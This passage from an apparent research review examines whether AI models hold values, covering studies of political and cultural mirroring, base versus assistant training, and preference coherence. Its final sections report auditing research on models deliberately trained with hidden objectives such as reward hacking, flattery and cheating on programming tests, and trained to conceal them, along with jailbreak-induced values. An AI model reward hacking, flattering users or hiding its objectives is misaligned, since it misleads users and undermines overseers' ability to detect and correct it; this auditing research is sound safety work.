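On either explanation, the lean does not meet the working definition of a held value, because it does not persist across users. The answers a person got from one of these models would depend heavily on whether their politics had come up. For example, a conservative would get the default answer if they never mentioned their politics, but might get something close to its opposite if they did.

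### Political labels and stated opinions

People may reveal their politics to an AI assistant by describing themselves or by arguing for a position. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* and found that models can respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other.

The study used 450 short invented news items, each with evidence for both sides of an American policy dispute. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, after which low-paid workers earn 20% more and 12% of small businesses report moving operations elsewhere. Thirteen models wrote a comment of up to 200 words on each item. The prompts included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the news, both, or neither. A panel of three models scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

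All 13 models moved towards the politics of the group described, and most also moved towards the stated opinion. A model's susceptibility is the gap between its shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 4.6 points for the descriptions and 10.3 for the opinions. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a gap of 15.8 for the descriptions and −5.2 for the opinions, meaning that it leaned left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. Models that were more susceptible to the descriptions tended to be less susceptible to the opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models.

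Someone who tested Kimi-K2.5 only with stated opinions would conclude that it does not mirror its users, and might even take its resistance for independence. The result with descriptions suggests that it does mirror them. The researchers did not find out why the model moved against the stated opinions. It may have been balancing the discussion by supplying the side that the user had left out.

Identity and opinion overlap in this study because the descriptions of a user's identity can include political opinions. The description of one group, "Faith and Flag Conservatives", says that they favour military strength over diplomacy, strongly support Donald Trump and want restrictions on abortion. The model therefore received several of the group's opinions, but not its opinion on the news item. The prompt also introduced the task as an analysis for a user with this background, which could encourage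 the model to tailor its answer. Fu and colleagues placed the descriptions in the system prompt and the opinions in the user's message, but swapping the positions in a small test with two models did not remove either effect.

When the description of a user conflicted with the opinion the user voiced, the description sometimes had the larger effect. For a user described as a committed conservative who voiced a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both shifted their answers right by nearly seven points. These results call for some caution because GPT-4.1 wrote the opinions in the voice of each group and may not always have argued for the intended side. One published example is supposed to be a right-leaning opinion on family leave from a left-leaning user, but it ends by calling for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". If the opinions written for conservatives had the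 same problem, some of them did not actually conflict with the user's description.

Fu and colleagues also found that mirroring was harder to spot when the prompt described the user than when it gave the user's opinion. The judges marked 18% of the comments as treating one position as the only defensible one when the prompt contained no information about the user, compared with 30% when it contained a description and 38% when it contained an opinion. A user who had mentioned a political background in passing might therefore receive a slanted comment that still looked fairly balanced.

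The researchers also gave five of the models a political role of their own in the system prompt. The role changed the models' starting answers, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's information then moved them. The role and the user's information therefore acted largely independently, which gives some support to the assumption in the street-closure example that the effects of mirroring and of an interface's default instruction add together. When the prompt contained both kinds of information about the user, however, the average shift was well below the sum of the separate shifts.

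### A law student's nationality

Mirroring was much weaker when the only information the models had about the user was their nationality. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used hypothetical violations of international law and swapped the countries involved, so that Russia attacked Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacked Russia in the other. The seven models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or argue for one of the two countries.

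In a side experiment, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying the user was a law student from either the attacking country or the country under attack. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers without knowing which user had received which. The researchers calculated an index from −1 to 1 by taking the proportion of cases in which the answers favoured the user's own country and subtracting the proportion in which they favoured the other, so a positive number means mirroring. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.12.

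Only the largest model from Alibaba's Qwen family had a statistically significant score. Its answers shifted towards the user's country in 21% of cases and away from it in 9%, and showed no clear direction in the rest. For another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 33% and 23%.

The answers changed, often substantially, when the user's nationality changed. But they differed by a similar amount in comparisons with a law student of no stated nationality, so part of the difference may come from adding any new sentence to a prompt. A researcher who measured only the size of the differences, not their direction, could have mistaken them for strong mirroring.

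The effect was probably weak partly because nationality predicts what a person wants to hear less well than party membership does. A Russian law student, for example, might not want a defence of Russia. The model also had less room to adapt its answers, because two of the four tasks specified which country it should defend.

However, when prompts contained no information about the user, the models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or real ones at peace. For example, the answers tended to favour Ukraine over Russia and South Korea over North Korea. Since the user's nationality had so little effect, these preferences would probably change less from user to user than the answers to the American questionnaires did. The judge may account for part of these preferences, because several became smaller when the researchers hid the countries' names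 from it.

### Two weeks of real conversation

People seldom state their politics to an assistant as explicitly as the test prompts researchers write for them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 American students and GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries per student. They then tested whether models answered new questions differently when given these conversations as context.

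For politics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on subjects such as immigration, taxes and abortion. Each student saw one explanation written with their conversations as context and one written without them, and rated from 1 to 4 how similar each was to their own views.

Having the conversations did not significantly increase the similarity for either model. The similarity was greater when the model could work out the student's politics. Each model described the student's political views, and the student rated the description from very inaccurate to very accurate. When the description was very accurate, the model's policy explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it made no guess. This kind of mirroring therefore depends on the user having revealed enough for the model to infer their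 politics.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the same students rated both the descriptions and the explanations. A student who rates generously would tend to rate both highly, and the researchers' equation has no term for that tendency.

The study found a different pattern in personal advice. Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that each narrator was in the wrong. They counted how often a model's reply did not suggest that the narrator had done anything wrong. With no context, the share of such replies ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

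A summary of the student's conversations, like the memory many chatbots keep about a user, raised Gemini's figure by 45 percentage points and Claude's by 33. It did not significantly change GPT-5.1's figure. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so part of the increase may come from this interface default. The full conversations, which came without that instruction, raised Gemini's figure by 12 points and Claude's by only 2.

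For Llama 4 Scout, conversations about facts and writing tasks raised the figure by 15 points, although they contained no information about the student. The model became more agreeable because the prompt was longer or looked more like an ongoing conversation, not because it was mirroring anyone. To attribute a change to mirroring, a study therefore needs a control in which the model receives the same amount of text with no information about the user.

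### Extracting values from conversations

Experiments like these depend on the researchers' choice of what the user reveals. Huang and colleagues instead looked for values in existing conversations between people and Claude.

The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated system removed private information, and the researchers filtered out conversations that were purely factual or unlikely to involve values, which left about 44%. A language model then labelled the values in Claude's replies and in the users' messages, and recorded how each reply treated the user's values. The system grouped these labels into broader categories, and the top-level categories were practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

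The most common labels were "professionalism", "clarity" and "transparency", which suit almost any assistant. To find values tied to particular situations, the researchers looked for those that appeared there more often than their overall frequency would predict. For example, Claude's replies emphasised historical accuracy unusually often when the subject was a controversial historical event. The same method revealed mirroring, such as replies that emphasised authenticity disproportionately often when the user had mentioned it.

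The labelling model was also Claude, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may have been biased toward finding values close to its own principles, such as helpfulness. Some labels may also oversimplify a reply, since what counts as expressing a value is inherently vague.

Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In another 6.6%, it reframed the user's values by acknowledging them and adding another perspective, most often when the user wanted psychological or interpersonal advice. The remaining conversations fell into four other categories.

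These percentages measure how often Claude agreed with people, but they give little evidence of why. For example, Claude might encourage anyone to be honest in an apology, or only users who had already said that honesty matters to them.

### Whether resistance reveals deeper values

Resistance is more informative because a model that simply mirrored its users would have gone along with them. Claude typically resisted when someone wanted unethical content or expressed moral nihilism, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that this resistance might show Claude "expressing its deepest, most immovable values", much as a person's core values emerge under pressure.

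This is a good reason to rule out mirroring as the explanation for a particular refusal, but it does not rule out the other causes. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid some kinds of content, so a refusal may come from a narrow habit learned for certain requests rather than a general concern about harm. All the conversations also took place in Anthropic's own app, where a system prompt instruction could have produced the same resistance.

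The comparison with a person under pressure is weaker still, because users were not assigned to conversations at random. The people who met resistance had different aims and made different requests from other users. If Claude refused to help a nihilist deceive someone, the cause might be the nihilism, the deception or the wording of the request. The data do not show how Claude would have responded if a devout person had made the same request, or if the nihilist had asked for help with a tax form.

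This also makes it hard to compare values. Claude might hold one value as firmly as another but never have to defend it, because few people challenge it. A preference for clear writing will rarely lead to open conflict, while a rule against helping with fraud may do so often. How often Claude resists users therefore depends partly on what they want, so Claude would look more principled in a week when more people asked for help with fraud.

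A researcher who looks only at cases where Claude resisted also misses the cases where it gave way. The same study found rare clusters of values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic had tried to train Claude to avoid. Huang and colleagues think these most likely came from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude may have defended some values in one conversation and abandoned them in another when given a cleverer prompt. To call a value immovable, a researcher would need to know how often people tried to make Claude abandon it and how often they succeeded.

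To find out, researchers could take requests that Claude had resisted and replay them many times, randomly varying the user's stated beliefs, the wording and the system prompt, and adding arguments or pressure in later messages. If Claude still resisted under all these changes, its resistance would nearly meet the working definition of a held value, whatever its origin.

The questionnaire experiment already has part of this design, because the researchers controlled who was asking. Even when the person asking claimed to be conservative, the six models' answers stayed closer to Democrats' on between 14% and 43% of the most partisan questions. If several models did this on the same questions, those answers would be more likely to reflect values the models hold than the overall lean would. On some of these questions, the models might only have misjudged what conservatives think, which the researchers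 could check by having each model predict the typical Republican answer.

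## Writing suggestions that lean towards Western culture

An assistant can be biased in what it assumes about a writer's life as well as in the opinions it favours. For example, it might suggest Christmas to someone in Delhi who is about to name a favourite festival. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested how such suggestions affect what people in India write. This early study first appeared in 2024 and used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

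### Four short pieces from India and the United States

The researchers recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete suggestions. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The tasks follow Geert Hofstede's picture of culture as an onion, with visible things such as food in the outer layers and values at the core, which the researchers tried to reach with the email.

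GPT-4o offered up to ten words whenever a writer paused. Its instructions gave the topic but no country or culture. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The researchers compared the essays by turning each one into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair, which is higher when two texts are more alike. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's essay on the same topic was 0.48 when both wrote without suggestions and 0.54 when both had them.

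A change in either group's writing could have produced that increase, so the researchers compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. Assistance brought the Indians' essays closer to the Americans' unaided essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' essays closer to the Indians' by 0.12. The shift towards American writing was larger, but suggestions that made everyone's writing more generic would also bring the groups together. The Indians also took more of their text from the assistant (53%, against 42% for the Americans), which could move their essays further even if the suggestions favoured neither culture. The statistical test for the main increase treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

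A classifier that guessed each writer's country from the essays was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart in those emails. Better grammar probably does not explain the drops in accuracy, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

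The essays illustrate what changed. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", though this essay also mentioned oil lamps and fireworks. An essay on biryani written without suggestions described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita and date chutney. One written with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and its aromatic rice. Different people wrote these essays, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the suggestions.

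There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. No Indian participant chose sushi without suggestions, while it appeared in three essays written with them. The share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same in both groups (3 of 24 and 5 of 36).

### A default that gives way to context

Before the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tried adding the line "Give American suggestions" to the model's instructions. GPT-4o started with Western suggestions and changed to Indian ones once the writer's text provided an Indian context, whether or not the line was included. The model therefore leaned Western without being told to, but unlike a held value, this lean did not persist across users.

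The pizza suggestion may be a guess about an unknown writer. If more people finish "My favourite food is" in English with pizza than with biryani, a model trained to predict text will suggest pizza without favouring Western food. Telling the model where the writer lives would probably remove much of this lean.

The guess does not explain why the suggestions for the Diwali essay turned to sweets and gifts, since the writer had already named an Indian festival. The product's ten-word limit may have contributed to the blandness of these suggestions, because it leaves little room for detail. Allowing longer suggestions would show how much of the blandness comes from the limit.

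### Evidence from a model without assistant training

Agarwal and colleagues link the Western lean to earlier findings that AI models favour Western norms. Training text is an obvious possible cause, but testing it would require an experiment that changes the text and keeps everything else the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran such an experiment on a different subject. It varied the pretraining text about AI, then gave every model the same assistant training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. Models pretrained on positive material about AI still behaved better than the baseline models on the paper's measures. A cultural version could vary the amount of Indian writing in the pretraining text and compare the finished models' suggestions.

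Checking an existing base model for a lean towards Western culture takes much less work. If the lean is present before assistant training, that training can't have caused it.

In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran in 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had done little to align. About 93% of its training text was English. The team asked the model to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differed from those most common in the United States, then discussed whether each summary had kept those values.

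Four of six summaries of an Australian law kept reasonably well its idea that owning a gun is a privilege, subject to public safety. Another warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. Only three of nine summaries preserved Simone de Beauvoir's criticism of men who want a woman to resist before she submits. One of the others turned it into dating advice, saying that women find nice men boring and dangerous men attractive. Of 20 summaries of a speech by Angela Merkel about Germany's duty to refugees, six were faithful and ten changed its values. Summaries of United Nations documents were more faithful, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording of those documents.

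These summaries are weak evidence of a specifically American lean. The researchers looked for texts that might conflict with mainstream American values, so many kinds of mistake could look like a shift towards those values. They needed to test texts with typical American values too. If GPT-3 had distorted those just as often, poor summarising would be the likelier explanation. One Merkel summary called, in German, for limits on immigration, a view that plenty of Germans also held.

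The prompt may also have contributed. Half of the English tests used the label "TL;DR", which people often put before a summary in an online forum. A base model continues the text it receives, so the label may have led it to produce an opinionated forum post.

OpenAI also kept changing GPT-3 during the tests without documenting the changes, so nobody can now repeat them exactly. Johnson and colleagues argue that even one bad summary in six matters, because rare outputs will appear unpredictably when a system has many users. This is a good reason to worry about harm, but one summary in six is weak evidence of which way a model usually leans. Johnson and colleagues do not claim to have found "fixed or internally held values" in GPT-3, only tendencies shaped by its training data.

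### Newer base models and their assistant versions

GPT-3's age is an advantage in one respect. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have learned from text written by other language models. If so, a base model could pick up a lean from another company's assistant, and the lean would seem to come from human writing.

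That caution applies to several recent studies that compare base models with their assistant versions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave American survey questions to both versions of a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The assistant versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The paper concludes that assistant training introduces the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it.

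Mirroring also seems to arise mostly in the later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that four of five base models changed their answers in response to biasing cues, such as an answer suggested in the prompt, only 0.2% to 4% as often as their assistant versions did. The researchers still found faint internal traces of these biases in the base models, and assistant training made those traces three to five times stronger. They also note that Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter and write some of the pretraining text for Qwen2.5, so at least one base model had indirectly received some assistant training.

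The effects of assistant training differ between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models prioritise cultural norms or a person's own preferences when the two conflict. Assistant training moved Llama clearly and Qwen slightly towards personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represents each model's values as a direction in space. Assistant training turned this direction by 83 and 89 degrees in two Llama 3.2 models, but by less than 7 degrees in earlier Llama models. So even within one family, base models can differ in how well they indicate the resulting assistant's values.

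This doesn't establish which stage of training led GPT-4o to suggest pizza. The partisan and cultural leans may have entered at different stages, and a base model could have a lean that is hard to see in its inconsistent answers until assistant training makes it visible.

Comparing a base model with its assistant version would be easier for autocomplete than for edited posts, because a base model can continue an essay without examples of the task in its prompt. A researcher could give both versions the openings of the Indian participants' essays and count the Western suggestions from each. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so outsiders would have to use another model family.

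### Users who saw a chart of the AI's values

Even if the source were known, the effect on users would not show how strongly the model leans. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the Indian and American experiment to test whether people rely less on an assistant after seeing a description of its values. All 149 participants received suggestions from GPT-4o.

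The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and put the answers in a bar chart. It rated family very important and politics not important at all. One group saw the chart before writing. A second group first answered the same questions about themselves, and a third also answered them, then saw their answers beside GPT-4o's. The baseline group saw no chart.

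| Group | Share of the essay from the AI | Similarity between essays |
|---|---|---|
| No chart | 36.4% | 0.531 |
| Chart only | 23.8% | 0.462 |
| Own answers, then chart | 29.7% | 0.581 |
| Own answers beside the AI's | 32.2% | 0.596 |

Gao and colleagues report that the chart reduced reliance by 20% on average. Only the group that saw the chart alone differed significantly from the baseline, and a test across all four groups found no significant difference (p = 0.127). Their significance tests also treated each person's two essays as if different people had written them.

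The comparison has a further problem, because the baseline group answered the values questions before writing and the chart-only group answered them afterwards. The questionnaire could therefore explain some of the gap. The second group is a fairer comparison because it differed from the baseline only in seeing the chart. Its fall in reliance was not significant, and its essays were more alike than the baseline group's, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

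If the fall in reliance is real, people changed how they used the same assistant. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so users were probably not rejecting sentences for expressing them. If the shift in an essay is proportional to the share of suggested text the writer keeps, seeing the chart alone would shrink the shift by about a third, even with no change in the model's lean.

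The difference between countries is firmer evidence for the same point. Across all the groups, Indians took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans took 18%, so the same lean in the suggestions could appear more than twice as large in India. But all the participants received suggestions, so the study cannot show whether the suggestions made Indian writing more Western.

### Whether a skew can be a value

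If researchers traced the Western lean to training text, it would be a training skew, but it could also be a value the model holds. People acquire values from their parents and schools, and we do not usually say that someone who learned honesty at home merely has a skew towards it. The remaining question is whether a model's dispositions are stable enough, and guide its behaviour enough, to be called values.

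In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI models have values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. If a model has values, they reason, its choices should be consistent, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Random choices would violate this rule in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models violated it in less than 1%.

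They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model favours it. Because a model's choices vary, each utility has an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

*P* = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

Here Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability, using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose outcome 1 about 73% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent in this sense when one set of averages and variances predicts its choices well. The fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow, and that these systems are more than biases parroted from the training text. They accept that models acquire their values in training, so on their view a skew can become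 one of a model's values.

The coherence finding is real, but it is weaker evidence of a model's values than it sounds. A model could rank cities by population with hardly any contradictions without wanting cities to grow. It could also rank outcomes coherently because it has learned how people usually rank them. The method may also hide some inconsistency. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent between the two outcomes, although its answers depended entirely on the order of the options.

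That dependence is the main reason for doubting that models have values at all. In the political questionnaires, for example, a sentence about the person asking moved most of the models' answers across the centre. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found another kind of inconsistency. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also judge that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers to such questions did not fit any single utility function. But the models were judging another person's preferences, and they might do that badly and still have stable preferences of their own.

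Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to what a model does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. This partly supports the view that models have values, because it means their choices have some structure. But it also makes stated preferences less trustworthy, and Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on those.

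### Preferences that did not motivate better work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct reply to *Utility Engineering*. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and confirmed that the answers were coherent. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly.

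Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three AI judges picked the better entry without knowing which prompt each came from.

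The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with 50% by chance. The models could have done better, because entries written with an added appeal to make a strong effort beat those written with the ordinary prompt 76.8% of the time. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the model's entry beat one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

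This last result complicates the conclusion. The models did respond to plainly harmful consequences, perhaps because their developers had trained them to avoid helping with harm. So a disposition from training can affect the quality of a model's work, even though the rankings from the forced choices did not affect it.

People usually try harder to bring about outcomes they care about, so the study is evidence against treating these rankings as goals. It is less informative about leans in writing, which concern what a model writes rather than how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice the models gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference might therefore influence which charity a model recommends without making it write a better essay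 for that charity's benefit.

Under this report's working definition, a coherent ranking is only partial evidence of a held value, because it shows that a disposition persists across many comparisons but only within one kind of question. A lean that met the rest of the definition would be a held value even if it came entirely from the training text.

GPT-4o's habit of suggesting Christmas fails that test, since a few words of Indian context were enough to change it. The bland account of Diwali might pass. A researcher could check by having the model describe Indian and Western festivals for Indian readers, for American readers and for no stated reader, in suggestions and in full essays, with and without a request for religious detail. If the model kept leaving the goddess out of Diwali but included the nativity when describing Christmas, the lean would begin to look like a value. If it reduced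 both festivals to food, family and gifts, it would only be showing a tendency to write generic descriptions.

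## Auditing a model whose hidden objective was known

The studies so far have mostly examined what models write. An auditor who can also inspect a model's training data and internal workings should have a better chance of finding out why it writes that way. To measure how much this access helps, researchers have planted an objective in a model and asked auditors who did not know the objective to find it.

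Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was reward hacking, or earning high training scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. They also trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

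### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors cannot repeat the exercise on the same model, because after the first audit they know its hidden objective. Later researchers therefore gave Marks's model to AI agents, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or being sceptical of laws to regulate AI.

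For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Both methods worked, so a model can acquire a behaviour just from training on documents that say it has that behaviour. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

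The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and in most trials had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without any access to the target's internals.

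Tools that read or changed the target's internals were less reliable. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained copies with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on copies with the stronger concealment training. One of these tools, meant to make the target more honest, led it to claim faults it did not have, and overall success with that tool was only 22.3%.

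One internal tool, a sparse autoencoder, did help with the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. It separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. Here it picked out features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But with the plain-text tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16. The auditor may also have used the internal evidence badly. When the target was a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to programming problems, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

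In another planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat alone. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the auditor learned whom to impersonate.

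In all of these audits, the researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen it in advance. Someone auditing an ordinary assistant has no known answer to check against, and the assistant may not have a single hidden objective to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The auditor also only had to name the behaviour, so it could succeed by reporting scepticism about AI regulation without working out whether documents or demonstrations had caused it.

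### Searching the training data, then retraining

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced the cause of a behaviour that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. The model was trained first on example answers and then on 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. After the second stage, it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, in circumstances that standard safety tests did not cover.

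Their search used the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. For 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, they took the average activations for a harmful answer and subtracted those for a harmless one. Averaging these differences gave a single list, *b*, which represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's to get a list *v*, then compared the two:

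score = (*b* · *v*) / (|*b*| |*v*|)

A score near 1 means training on the pair should push the model towards the behaviour. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it. GPT-4o had graded the answers, and these grades looked like mistakes.

A search like this can only identify possible causes, because a pair may resemble the behaviour without having caused it. Xiao and Aranguri therefore changed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeated the preference training. As a control, they did the same with 30,000 random pairs. With the original data, the model gave harmful answers to the test prompts 7.6% of the time.

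| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs | Harmful answers, highest-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| Accepted and rejected answers swapped | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Removing the suspected pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, far more than removing random pairs did, which is strong evidence that the suspected pairs caused much of it. Swapping the answers in the suspected pairs reduced it by 78%, but swapping them in random pairs also reduced it by about a third. The random swaps probably weakened the whole preference stage, and the model had hardly shown the behaviour before that stage. Three random removals of different sizes gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise from retraining.

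Simpler searches also worked. When the researchers had an AI judge rate the answers for toxicity and removed only the 3,000 most suspicious pairs, the rate fell to 3.5%. The evidence for a cause therefore comes mainly from the retraining, whichever method is used to choose the pairs to remove.

The same procedure could test whether the raters' approval explains why assistants make people sound more extreme. The researcher would remove the pairs in which the accepted answer takes a stronger position than the rejected one, retrain the model, and have it write the same paragraphs again.

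If the lean survived, an earlier stage of training could still have caused it. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' positions on abortion and three other topics barely changed during preference training on two popular datasets, with any of the three algorithms tested. The models mostly kept the positions they had learned from example answers. This is compatible with the result for OLMo 2, since a dataset can teach a model to comply with harmful requests even if the paired answers in it rarely differ in political position.

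The example answers may not be the original source either. Ceron and colleagues found more politically engaged text in pretraining data than in the data for later stages. Their evidence that this text shapes a model's politics is correlational. Testing it directly would mean repeating the pretraining, which costs far more than repeating the preference stage. Outsiders can seldom repeat even the preference stage. According to Xiao and Aranguri, OLMo is the only recent, competitive family of open models whose developers release the necessary data and intermediate versions.

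### Finding a partisan direction and changing it

An auditor who has the finished model but not its training data can still study its activations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a simple classifier on the activations at each of its 32 layers to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier at layer 18 would score the Republican's higher about 94% of the time.

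The classifier's weights define a direction, *w*, in the space of possible activations. If *h* is the model's activations for a text, *h* · *w* measures how far the text lies towards the Republican end. This shows that the model's activations contain information about party, but not that the information affects what the model writes. To test that, Tam changed the activations at layer 18 while the model was writing. With *w* scaled to length 1, the two changes are:

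removal: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

push: *h*′ = *h* + *αw*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards the Republican end and a negative one towards the Democratic end. With a negative *α*, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer health coverage. With a positive *α*, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed a quotation to a real Republican congressman. Tam could not trace the quotation to anything the congressman had said.

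The pushes did not always have the expected effect. Both produced responses opposing the repeal of Obamacare, though in different styles. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the rightward push produced an argument that a larger court would be constitutional, while the leftward push produced a made-up warning from Barack Obama against adding seats.

Removing the direction had uneven effects too. It produced a plain description of Bernie Sanders, but the text on Medicare for All still sounded conservative, and some other texts still leaned left. Tam suggests that the remaining lean may be spread throughout the model, that the model may represent party along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the removal took out. Some evidence supports more than one direction. Subtracting the average Democratic activations from the average Republican ones gave a direction that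 separated the parties much less well, ranking a pair of tweets correctly only about 72% of the time.

Removing a direction is a more useful test than pushing along it for explaining an existing lean, because it tests whether the model's ordinary output depends on that direction. Deleting a line from a system prompt similarly tests whether the output depends on that line. Pushing shows that the direction can change the output, much as adding a hidden instruction does.

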